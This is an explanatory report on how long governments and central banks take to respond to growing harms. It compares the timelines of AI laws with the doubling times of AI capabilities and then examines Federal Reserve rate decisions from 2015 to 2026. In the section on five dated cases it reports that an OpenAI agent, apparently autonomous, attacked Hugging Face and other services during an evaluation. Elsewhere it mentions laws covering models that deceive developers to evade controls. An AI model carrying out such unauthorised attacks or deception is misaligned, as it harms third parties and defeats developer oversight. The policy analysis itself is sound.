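A gradual response made the system more stable. With learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, runaway occurred in 16 percent of runs when punishment increased smoothly with the alarm, and in 64 percent when it switched on abruptly at a threshold. Half of that increase came over a small part of the range between the two, where the rate rose from 28 to 52 percent. This is a reason for caution about triggers, because a rule that does nothing below a threshold and a great deal above it is the most abrupt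 response possible. The concern applies less to a safeguard that stays in force once a test has triggered it, because developers cannot wait for it to lapse.

Itkin also derived a critical delay for a simplified version of the model, which is the π/2 limit for harm that does not grow by itself. Close to the balance between reward and punishment, radical behavior has no growth rate of its own, and the share of radical agents can't exceed 100 percent. The simulations therefore support gradual responses to bounded harms, but they don't show that a gradual response would control a harm that doubles every few months.

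A second paper, Itkin's *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (2026), added errors in the regulator's classification of online content. It tested seven delays with four levels and kinds of error, in 1,400 runs. Runaway occurred in 6 percent of runs at delays of up to four steps, 16 percent at six steps and 30 percent at eight, regardless of the level or kind of error. Frequent false alarms roughly doubled a measure of regulatory failure that combines missed dangers, wrongly suppressed content and the cost of enforcement, and the increase was about the same at every delay.

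Itkin concludes that delay and error are separate problems, so solving one does not solve the other. The design partly guarantees this result, because the alarm signal comes from what the agents actually do, and classification errors affect only how severely the regulator treats particular agents. A regulator who relies on incomplete incident reports has errors in the alarm itself, which could easily make the effects of delay worse.

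Both simulations are abstract, and their steps do not correspond to any number of days. Itkin also cites a more realistic model by Truong and colleagues (2025), in which removing illegal content from a platform had almost no effect once the delay exceeded about two weeks. Posts spread in days, so moderation can come far too late even with a lag that would be very short for legislation.

### Harms that level off, bans and slower growth

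No harm doubles forever. A fraud stops spreading when criminals run out of victims, and growth usually slows well before that. Suppose growth falls in a straight line from a, when harm is small, to zero at some ceiling. The critical lag then depends on how much harm the government tolerates:

critical lag = 1 ÷ (a × (1 − 2 × tolerated level ÷ ceiling))

If the government tolerates a quarter of the maximum harm, the critical lag is twice as long as the one in the table. If it tolerates half the maximum or more, harm near the tolerated level no longer grows by itself, and a gentle reaction works at any lag. This is reassuring when the maximum harm is low. But if the harm could disable a country's hospitals, the government would tolerate only a tiny fraction of the maximum, and the critical lag would be almost the same as in the table.

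The model does not describe a complete ban either, because a ban's strength does not depend on the latest harm figure. A government that can stop the whole activity can do so after any lag without causing swings, but the lag determines how much damage occurs before the ban. The ban also has to reach everyone involved, which is difficult once a developer has published an AI model's weights.

Policy can also change the growth rate, a. The critical lag is 1/a, so halving the growth rate doubles the critical lag. A reactive policy with an eight-month lag cannot control a harm that doubles every four months. If limits on how quickly companies release new systems lengthened the doubling time to seven months, the critical lag would rise from 5.8 to 10.1 months, and reaction could work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a related point about what it calls control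 lag. A response that takes longer than the interval between major changes to AI systems need not be dangerous if developers can postpone deployment until the safeguards are ready. The delay must begin before the harm outgrows the response, so a government relying on it needs a forecast or a rule agreed in advance.

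## How long AI policy takes and how fast AI risks grow

The critical lag for a reactive policy is about 1.44 times the harm's doubling time. Comparing a real policy with that limit requires the date of each step and a growth rate for the harm. The dates are fairly easy to find, but most of the growth rates measure what AI systems can do, and only a few measure damage.

### Five cases, dated

In the cases below, the recognition lag ends when officials formally propose the response they later adopt, so it includes any years when they knew about the problem but had not yet proposed that response. The decision lag ends when the law passes, and the implementation lag ends when its duties begin to apply.

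Sexual deepfakes, fake sexual images of real people, became widely known in December 2017, when journalists reported on face-swapped videos of actresses that a Reddit user had posted. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, after boys at schools in Texas and New Jersey used AI to make nude pictures of classmates. President Trump signed it in May 2025. The ban on publishing such images applied at once, but platforms had until May 2026 to set up a way of removing them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that duty, and its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains what victims can do if a platform misses the 48-hour deadline.

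California regulated companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, much faster. In February 2024, a 14-year-old in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot from the company Character.AI. His mother sued in October, and a California senator introduced SB 243 the following January. The law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

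The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act became law in June 2024, but its duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring will apply only from December 2027, after the EU postponed them. The duties for AI in products such as medical devices will apply from August 2028.

The other two cases are recent, and the official responses are unfinished. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, recorded some of its largest jumps in the models' hacking ability in April 2026. In December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was still calling for action in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

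The cyberattack on Hugging Face became public within days. *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the company's confirmation on July 20. Two days later, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged its models were responsible. By July 30, OpenAI had disclosed that four more services were affected, according to *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026).

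The table gives the number of months each step took in brackets.

| Case | Problem starts | Response proposed | Law passed | Duties apply | Total months | Source of dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual deepfakes (Take It Down Act) | Dec 2017 | June 2024 (78) | May 2025 (11) | May 2026 (12) | 101 | The Act and its history in Congress |
| Companion chatbots (SB 243) | Feb 2024 | Jan 2025 (11) | Oct 2025 (9) | Jan 2026 (3) | 23 | Court filings; the bill's history |
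| High-risk AI (EU AI Act) | No single date | April 2021 | June 2024 (38) | Dec 2027 (42) or Aug 2028 (50) | 80 or 88 | The Act as amended |
| AI-found software flaws | April 2026 | Unfinished | Unfinished | Unfinished | 8 so far | AISI; NCSC |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 2026 | Unfinished | Unfinished | Unfinished | 5 so far | Fadilpašić; Alspach |

The first two laws were reactions to harm, and any new rule prompted by the Hugging Face attack would be too. The AI Act was based mostly on forecasts. The Commission wrote duties for whole categories of use because it expected those uses to be dangerous, though Europeans had already seen some of the harm the Act addresses. The most famous case was in the Netherlands, where the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm while wrongly accusing thousands of parents of benefit fraud. The NCSC's appeal is also closer to a forecast, since it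 asks organizations to prepare for what AI models can now do.

The totals depend heavily on the start date. If the deepfake problem that Congress addressed began with the school cases of October 2023, the lag was 31 months rather than 101. The start date can also change as earlier cases come to light. In September 2025 a Colorado family sued Character.AI over the death of their 13-year-old daughter in November 2023. Counting from her death would make the chatbot lag 26 months.

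The slowest step also differed from case to case. Congress passed the Take It Down Act within a year of its introduction, but it was introduced more than six years after the first reports. Virginia had extended its law against sharing intimate images to cover deepfakes by July 2019, so Congress could have acted much sooner. The AI Act will take longer to implement than it took to negotiate.

None of these totals includes the effect lag, which is hard to measure. Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, a few weeks before SB 243 applied. This could have been an early effect of the law, but the company was also facing lawsuits from several families.

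Forecasting did not prevent a long lag in the EU either. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations, and they applied from August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release. For the most prominent AI systems, the Act was therefore partly a reaction to a development the Commission had not predicted.

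### What reporting duties can speed up

Governments have tried to shorten the recognition lag by requiring developers to report serious incidents. Three sets of rules give deadlines:

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
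| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Due to apply from January 2027 |

Developers can use the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that does not sign the code must still report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Act does not specify a number of days.

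These deadlines are very short compared with the recognition lags in the first table, but they start only when the developer learns of the incident (in New York, when it determines that one has occurred). If a chatbot contributes to a death and the family finds the conversations months later, a 10-day deadline does not shorten that delay. Starting the deadline at that point also gives a company some reason not to look very hard for incidents.

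SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" leaves larger gaps. It covers four kinds of incident. Two, theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if someone is killed or injured. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside tests designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

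The attack on Hugging Face may well fall outside all four categories. Nobody has reported an injury or damage on that scale, and according to Alspach the attack happened while OpenAI was evaluating its models. Whether the fourth category applies depends on what the evaluation was designed to provoke. So the law may not have required a report of the best-known incident at a leading AI company, even though it is the law most directly aimed at such incidents.

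SB 53 is also poorly suited to companion chatbots. A single suicide is far below its threshold for a catastrophe, and the law covers only developers that have trained models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. SB 243 requires separate reports, but only annually and starting in July 2027. They will include the number of times a company referred users to crisis services, which should eventually give California a crude growth rate.

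Even perfect reporting would have a limited effect. If California had learned of the Florida death the day it happened and a senator had introduced SB 243 at once, the law would still have needed 12 months to pass and take effect. For deepfakes, faster reports would have saved almost no time, because newspapers had covered the problem for years before Congress acted.

### How fast capabilities are growing

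The newest measurements show AI capabilities improving very fast. AISI tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model must break into. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time. The range had stronger security than the one a model first completed in April, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so an ordinary customer might not be able to get the same results.

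METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, reported faster progress in two studies in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Its main finding, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), was that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

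*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached these figures.

The second study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also found that those capabilities were becoming harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. METR gives a set of software tasks to people and models, then fits a curve that relates each model's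 success rate to the time people needed. Its older tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the best models have reached that limit.

The doubling times below come from tests run before the latest models appeared. METR (2026) published its software estimates in January. AISI's estimates are from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and those of Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, are from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The last column gives the critical lag, assuming the harm grows as fast as the capability.

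| Capability | Period | Doubling time (months) | Critical lag (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking (AISI, estimate of February 2026) | Since late 2024 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| Hacking (AISI, estimate of November 2025) | Earlier models | 8 | 11.5 |
| Hacking (Lyptus) | Since 2024 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Hacking (Lyptus) | Since 2019 | 9.8 | 14.1 |
| Software (METR) | Since 2024 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Software (METR) | Since 2023 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
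| Software (METR) | Since 2019 | 6.4 | 9.3 |

All three groups found faster growth in recent years, and two models that AISI tested in spring 2026 were well above even its faster trend. METR's finding about Anthropic would halve the doubling time again if it applied to task length, but it might not, because METR measured progress at Anthropic with a different index.

The trends are more robust than the individual scores. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. When AISI left out any one model, its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

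A better reason to doubt the fastest figures is that part of the growth since early 2024 came over a range of task lengths where progress is easier. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR put the time horizons of leading models in early 2024 at a few minutes, which is within the easier range.

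Naam (2026) makes a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work, he estimates that horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer than the ones the companies see in practice, at 80 percent reliability. If that gap stayed constant, horizons in real work would still grow at the same rate, about five doublings behind. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026, which is evidence against using benchmark doubling times for events outside the laboratory. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence compared with several years of tests, though.

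The critical lag is also based on a constant growth rate. If AI is now speeding up AI research, as METR believes, the doubling time may keep falling. A lag that is short enough this year could then be too long next year.

### How fast harm is growing

A model that can do tasks twice as long does not cause twice as much harm, because an attacker still has to get access to it, get past its safeguards and find a victim with inadequate defenses. AISI says its doubling times do not show how well models would perform against defended, real-world systems.

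Access is the easiest of these to measure. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months. If the gap holds, the abilities that alarmed officials in April 2026 should be freely available by about November. A bill introduced in April and passed as quickly as SB 243 would not apply until the following spring.

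The best recent data on harm itself are counts of software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers use to break into computers. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the 2026 count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Allowing for the six weeks left in the year, the annual count was doubling about every ten months.

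Defenders report many of the recorded flaws so that someone can fix them, and a flaw that nobody exploits may do no damage. VulnCheck found that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent. Since the number of recorded flaws has doubled, the number exploited has doubled too, to about 1,400. Nobody has a comparable count of the damage, which depends much more on which flaws attackers exploit than on how many.

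In *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), Deeptrace, a company that sold detection software, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as seven months before. Pornography made up 96 percent of them. The number probably did not keep doubling every seven months until 2026, since that would imply tens of millions of videos.

AI risks can also grow in jumps. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse images, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Video generators probably became good enough for this use during the year; steady growth would have required the number to double every month and a half. A government would have had little reason to expect the 2025 figure from the 2024 one.

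The closest measure of growth in overall AI harm comes from Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 233 reported incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023. That corresponds to a doubling time of about 19 months, though such counts depend on what people report. There is no usable growth rate for suicides linked to chatbots, discrimination by hiring systems, or most other high-risk uses under the AI Act. Growth in observed harm is not a useful measure for AI-assisted biological attacks, because the aim is to prevent the first one.

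### Comparing the lags with the doubling times

A reactive policy is inside the critical lag if its lag is less than 1.44 times the doubling time. If the doubling time is unknown, one can still calculate how slow growth would have to be for the policy to meet this condition.

| Case | Lag (months) | Doubling time of harm (months) | Lag ÷ doubling time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deepfakes, from the first reports | 101 | 7 (in 2019) | 14 | Outside, unless later growth was slower than a doubling every 70 months |
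| Deepfakes, from the school cases | 31 | Unknown | Unknown | Cannot be judged; inside if slower than 22 months |
| Companion chatbots | 23 | Unknown | Unknown | Cannot be judged; inside if slower than 16 months |
| High-risk AI in the EU | 80 or 88 | Unknown | Unknown | Cannot be judged; a reaction this slow would need 56 or 61 months |
| AI-found software flaws | 8 so far | About 10 | 0.8 so far | Inside until about June 2027 |
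| Attack on Hugging Face | 5 so far | Unknown | Unknown | Cannot be judged |

Congress almost certainly reacted too late to control the early spread of deepfakes. Even Virginia's law came 19 months after the first reports, enough time for 2.7 doublings at the 2019 rate. The implications for the future are less clear, because the Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove a new image without further action by Congress. In a simulation by Truong and colleagues, removing illegal content had almost no effect after a much longer delay of two weeks. Congress took a hundred months to create this procedure, but that delay does not recur with every image.

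Whether California's lag on chatbots was within the limit depends on how fast the harm grew. If it grew as fast as the AI Index's incidents, the lag was about 1.2 doubling times, which is within the limit but leaves little room for error. In the one-equation model, the strength of the response would have to be between a and about 1.25a. If the harm doubled every year, the same lag would exceed the limit. California could not have known which growth rate was right when it passed SB 243, and the first reports under the law are still more than half a year away.

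The critical lag does not apply to the AI Act in the same way, because the Act was based on a forecast. In April 2021, that forecast had to extend almost seven years ahead. At METR's long-run rate, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double about twelve times in those 80 months.

Software flaws are the only case where officials still have time by this measure, but a binding rule would have to work by about June 2027. None of the laws above went from proposal to application in less than 12 months, so a bill introduced in December 2026 would probably apply in December 2027 at the earliest, about two doublings after the surge began. Rules written earlier can help sooner. From September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which the Commission proposed in 2022, requires manufacturers to report exploited flaws within 24 hours of learning about them.

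A twelve-month response is too slow for any harm that doubles faster than about every eight months, even if officials recognize the harm on the first day. Most of the capability doubling times are shorter than that, so a harm that kept pace with capabilities would usually grow too fast for new legislation. Governments can act much faster with existing powers, as when the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

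## What happened when the Federal Reserve acted early and then waited

An agency that has the power to act still has to decide when to use it. The Federal Reserve can change its interest rate at any meeting, and between 2015 and 2022 it tried two opposite approaches. It first raised its rate because it predicted inflation, but very little followed. It then decided to wait until inflation appeared, and when it did, the Fed waited another year before raising its rate.

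### Raising rates on a forecast

In December 2015, the Fed raised its interest rate from near zero, where it had been for seven years, to between 0.25 and 0.5 percent, although inflation was below the 2 percent target. *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s* (Eggertsson and Kohn, 2023) attributes the decision to unemployment, which was 5 percent and falling. Officials thought the economy reached maximum employment, the most it can sustain without pushing up inflation, at an unemployment rate of 4.9 percent. They forecast that a tight labor market would gradually bring inflation up to target.

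By December 2018 the Fed had raised its rate nine times, by a total of 2.25 percentage points. Unemployment fell to 3.7 percent by July 2019, far below the supposed limit. Inflation came close to 2 percent in late 2018 but was below it again by the following summer, when the Fed began cutting its rate.

The estimate of 4.9 percent was probably wrong, because unemployment fell much further than officials had forecast in December 2015 and still did not push inflation past the target for long. The rate rises probably do not explain why more inflation did not follow, since the forecasts already assumed faster rises than the Fed made. Officials expected four in 2016 and made one.

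Many officials came to see the rate rises as a mistake, for two reasons. First, they had misjudged maximum employment. Their median estimate of normal unemployment was 4.4 percent by 2019 and 4 percent by 2021. Second, low unemployment seemed to cause little inflation. One widely cited estimate was that a one-point fall in unemployment adds 0.34 points to inflation, so unemployment 1.2 points below its normal rate would add only about 0.4 points. If so, the Fed had given up jobs to prevent a very small harm. Lael Brainard, then a Fed governor, argued against raising rates to prevent "high inflation that is unlikely to materialize".

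Romer and Romer (2026), in *An Early Retrospective on Monetary Policy in the Powell Era*, are less critical of the early rises and judge the 2018 increases reasonable. After the last of them, the Fed's policy rate was still about half a point below the Fed's estimate of its long-run level, and forecasts put unemployment a full point below the natural rate. In the three months to February 2020, inflation excluding food and energy ran at an annual rate of 2.4 percent. The pandemic then began, so nobody can know whether this was the start of the predicted inflation.

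### Rules designed to avoid the last mistake

The Fed adopted a new policy framework in August 2020. Under the old framework, the Fed was committed to reducing "deviations" of employment from its maximum in either direction, because it expected too much employment to cause inflation later. The new framework replaced "deviations" with "shortfalls", so high employment alone was no longer a reason to raise rates. The Fed also said that after long periods of inflation below 2 percent, it would aim for inflation moderately above 2 percent for some time.

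Officials had a good reason to want slightly more inflation. When inflation is low, interest rates tend to be low too, and because the Fed cannot cut its rate much below zero, it has little room for cuts in a recession.

In September 2020 the Fed went further, adopting guidance under which it would no longer raise rates because of a forecast. It said it expected to keep its rate near zero until employment had reached its maximum *and* inflation had risen to 2 percent and was on track to exceed it moderately. Eggertsson and Kohn point out that it also deleted a sentence about assessing "realized and expected" economic conditions.

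Another commitment slowed the process. The Fed was buying $120 billion of bonds a month to hold down long-term interest rates. Officials said they would give plenty of warning before slowing these purchases, and would end them before raising the policy rate. Even if the economy needed higher rates, the Fed would therefore have to give warning and gradually wind down its purchases first.

Two committee members dissented in September. Robert Kaplan of the Dallas Fed wanted more freedom to change course, while Neel Kashkari of the Minneapolis Fed wanted to wait until core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, had reached 2 percent on a sustained basis. The statement let the committee adjust policy if risks emerged, but the committee never used this escape clause.

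### How forward guidance works

The Fed made these statements because expectations about its rate affect the economy before the rate changes. The interest rate on a two-year loan is roughly the average of the short-term rates that lenders expect over those two years, plus a premium for risk. If they expect zero in the first year and 2 percent in the second, they will charge about 1 percent. If the Fed persuades them it will keep its rate at zero for both years, the two-year rate falls toward zero at once.

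Guidance can raise borrowing costs in the same way, as it did before the first rate increase of 2022. Households and firms still take as long to respond, but they start sooner, which shortens the lag.

A central bank can forecast its own policy or make a promise about it. In 2012 Jeffrey Campbell and three colleagues at the Chicago Fed called forecasts "Delphic", after the Greek oracle, and promises "Odyssean", after Odysseus, who had himself tied to a mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. A bank that forecasts low rates because it expects a weak economy can raise them if the economy turns out strong. A bank that promises low rates agrees to keep them low even when it would rather raise them. A promise can stimulate spending more than a forecast, but only if people believe the bank will keep it.

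The September 2020 guidance was ambiguous. According to the meeting's minutes, it was not an unconditional commitment, but Eggertsson and Kohn conclude that the committee treated the employment condition as binding. In 2021 the Fed kept its promise for too long, which is the opposite of the problem Kydland and Prescott had warned about, that a central bank would be tempted to break its promises.

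### From the first price rises to the first rate rise

The table combines figures from Eggertsson and Kohn with Romer and Romer's chronology. Inflation is the 12-month change in the Fed's preferred price index.

| Month | Inflation | Labor market | What the Fed did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2021 | 1.6% core | Still recovering from the pandemic | Kept its rate near zero and bought $120 billion of bonds |
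| March | 2.7% overall | 6.1% unemployment; 0.88 vacancies per unemployed person | No change |
| April–May | Core rises toward 3% | Vacancies outnumber the unemployed by May | No change; Kaplan and Dallas Fed researchers warn of a tight labor market |
| June–August | Core above 3%, but some narrower measures slow | Unemployment keeps falling | Powell promises notice before slower bond purchases, then argues that inflation is probably temporary |
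| September–October | Broad measures speed up again | 4.8% unemployment in September | Says it may soon slow bond purchases |
| November | 4.8% core | 4.2% unemployment | Begins to slow purchases |
| December | Still rising | Latest figures show 1.6 vacancies per unemployed person | Slows purchases faster but keeps the employment condition |
| January 2022 | Well above 2% | Strong | Says a rise will "soon be appropriate" |
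| March | 5.4% core | 3.6% unemployment; about 2 vacancies per unemployed person | Ends purchases and raises its rate by 0.25 points |

Consumer price inflation, a different and usually higher measure, peaked at 8.9 percent in June 2022. The Fed then raised its rate by 0.75 points at four meetings in a row. By July 2023 it had raised the rate by a total of 5.25 points in 16 months, more than twice the increase of 2015 to 2018 in less than half the time.

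Officials had noticed the inflation from the start, but they and most private forecasters expected it to fade because many of the price rises were in a few kinds of goods that were scarce during the pandemic. As late as the end of 2021, the median forecast was for inflation to fall from around 5 percent to about 2.5 percent in 2022.

They also had trouble judging maximum employment, for which the guidance gave no number. The share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job was still below its pre-pandemic level, which suggested that more people could return to work. But there were more job openings than unemployed people. Eggertsson and Kohn suspect that the new framework encouraged officials to trust the signs of weakness, since it made a shortfall of jobs the more serious error.

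The Fed waited because it required a condition besides inflation to be met before it raised its rate, and because it forecast that the inflation it saw would go away. A bank that reacted only to measured inflation would have started raising its rate in 2021, so the Fed's delay was not a simple case of reacting to observed harm.

Even that optimistic forecast pointed to higher rates. Suppose output is on trend and the normal real interest rate is 0.5 percent, roughly what Fed officials assumed at the time. With inflation at the forecast 2.5 percent, the Taylor rule gives an interest rate of 3.25 percent. With core inflation at 4.8 percent, as it was in November 2021, the rule gives 6.7 percent. Romer and Romer also conclude that keeping the rate near zero for so long was unreasonable, even given the mistaken forecasts.

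### The guidance trap and the inflation bias

Orphanides (2023) argues in *The Forward Guidance Trap* that the Fed loosened policy during 2021 without changing its rate. If a central bank promises to stay at zero while expected inflation rises from 2 to 3 percent, the real interest rate falls from −2 to −3 percent. Borrowing becomes cheaper just when it should become more expensive, which adds to inflation.

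Orphanides blames the delay on a change in the Fed's guidance. In July 2020 the Fed had said it would hold its rate until it was confident that the economy was "on track" to meet its goals, which allowed it to act on an improving forecast. From September it waited for actual outcomes instead. In November 2021, with inflation far above target, Powell told reporters that the Fed had "not focused on whether we meet the liftoff test" because employment was not yet at its maximum.

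He recommends that central banks instead announce a rule that raises the interest rate as the inflation forecast rises. Investors could still predict policy, but their predictions would change with the economy. The rule depends on the accuracy of its forecast. Forecasts in 2021 were poor, but the rule would at least have started moving the rate in the right direction.

Eggertsson and Kohn make a separate argument about the word "shortfalls". They show that a central bank that worries only about too little employment will tend to produce too much inflation if its policy works with a lag. The bank has to set its rate before it knows how strong demand will be, and it can reduce the risk of a shortfall by aiming for more employment than the economy can sustain.

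A simple example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose employment ends up one point above or one point below where the bank aims, with equal probability, and each point of employment adds a third of a point to inflation. The bank wants to minimize the squared employment miss plus the squared inflation miss. If it counts employment misses in both directions, it should aim exactly for maximum employment. If it counts only shortfalls and aims x points too high, its expected loss is:

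expected loss = ½ × (1 − x)² + (1/9) × (x² + 1)

The loss is smallest when x is about 0.8, which puts inflation about 0.3 points above target on average. The bank might well accept that in return for more jobs. But if each extra point of employment in a tight labor market really adds a full point to inflation, inflation will be 0.8 points too high on average and 1.8 points too high when demand is strong.

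Eggertsson and Kohn cite evidence that inflation becomes more sensitive to employment when workers are scarce. The low estimate of 0.34 for that sensitivity came from a period when workers were seldom scarce. Kydland and Prescott's inflation bias arises only when a central bank wants more employment than the economy can sustain, whereas the bias here requires only a policy lag and a central bank that fears one kind of mistake more than the other. The Fed had deliberately chosen some upward bias in inflation to offset the risk of interest rates being stuck at zero.

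### How much the delay mattered

The Fed's delay may have affected inflation less than the dates suggest. In *Closing Remarks*, a conference speech, former Fed chair and Treasury secretary Janet Yellen (2026) agrees that the Fed was late but denies that loose monetary policy caused the inflation. She cites Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard, who found that supply problems, rather than wage pressures, were the main cause. She also cites work by David Reifschneider, who found that if the Fed had followed various Taylor-type rules, inflation would have been only a few tenths of a point lower and unemployment meaningfully higher.

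Eggertsson and Kohn accept part of this. They think an earlier response would have lowered peak inflation somewhat and allowed gentler rate rises later, but would not have prevented the surge. They still disagree with Bernanke and Blanchard, partly over method. Bernanke and Blanchard assume that a tight labor market affects prices only through wages. In other work, Eggertsson and Pierpaolo Benigno also allow a direct effect, and find that supply shocks raise prices more when workers are scarce. On that view, the Fed may still be partly responsible for inflation attributed to supply shocks.

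Inflation also rose around the world, reaching 10 percent in the euro area in late 2022 and peaking at 4.4 percent in Japan in early 2023. Disrupted supply chains affected both economies as well as the United States, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised food and energy prices. But the euro area is a poor control group for the Fed, because Orphanides thinks the European Central Bank made the same mistake. Japan's central bank also kept its rate low, but Orphanides considers that correct because investors still expected inflation there to stay well below 2 percent over the medium term. Whether it was a mistake to keep rates low therefore depended on the outlook for inflation in each economy.

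Once the Fed acted, inflation fell sharply in 2023 without a recession, helped by the end of the supply problems. This is consistent with the worked version of Svensson's model, in which excess inflation doubles about every two and a half years and the critical lag is about three and a half years. The Fed took a year to raise its rate after inflation passed the target, and Kugler estimates that the first rise needed another one to two years to have its full effect. The Fed was late, but the total lag of two to three years was still shorter than the critical lag.

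Yellen concludes that central banks should usually ignore price rises caused by supply shocks, unless people begin to expect lasting inflation. Romer and Romer want a response whenever inflation threatens to last, even if expectations are stable, because the post-pandemic inflation caused great stress and anger and damaged trust in institutions. Nobody has settled this disagreement, and the answer depends partly on how many job losses are acceptable to prevent a given amount of inflation.

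### What the Fed changed afterwards

In August 2025 the Fed dropped the "shortfalls" wording and the plan to make up for low inflation with higher inflation later. The new framework still accepts that employment can sometimes exceed its estimated maximum without causing inflation. But Powell said preemptive action would probably be warranted if a tight labor market threatened stable prices, so the Fed could again raise its rate based on a forecast.

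The Federal Reserve began by cutting its interest rate by 0.75 percentage points between September and December 2025, although inflation had been above target for more than four years. Romer and Romer consider the cuts questionable for that reason.

Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Powell in May 2026, removed forward guidance from the committee's statement at his first meeting in June. He justified the change by saying that the Fed uses market prices to judge the economy, but that those prices contain no new information if investors only repeat what the Fed has told them (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference*, 2026). Bernanke and Woodford had found a similar problem with targeting private forecasts.

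In an August speech, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) adds that promises about interest rates limit officials' freedom and that the 2021 guidance may have slowed the response to inflation. He also declined to announce a rule for how the Fed would react to new data, because he doubts that anyone understands the economy well enough to write one. He agrees with Orphanides that knowledge of the economy is limited, but he rejects Orphanides's proposal to deal with this by following a rule.

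The first results are mixed. Between the June and July meetings, market interest rates rose unusually fast although the Fed had not changed its own rate. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) for July 29, Warsh suggested that less guidance may have helped investors respond to economic news directly. If so, expectations can shorten the lag without guidance. But the Fed still publishes its officials' rate projections. In June, nine officials projected a rise by the end of the year, which investors could easily read as guidance.

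The committee voted nine to three in July to keep its rate unchanged. Axios' *Fed leaves rates steady, with internal dissent* (2026) lists Kashkari among the three who wanted an increase. In 2020, he had wanted to wait even longer than his colleagues to raise rates. Waller said in July that "sternly staring at inflation until it melts" was not an option, according to Wiseman's *Fed chair Warsh holds news conference after latest interest rate decision*.

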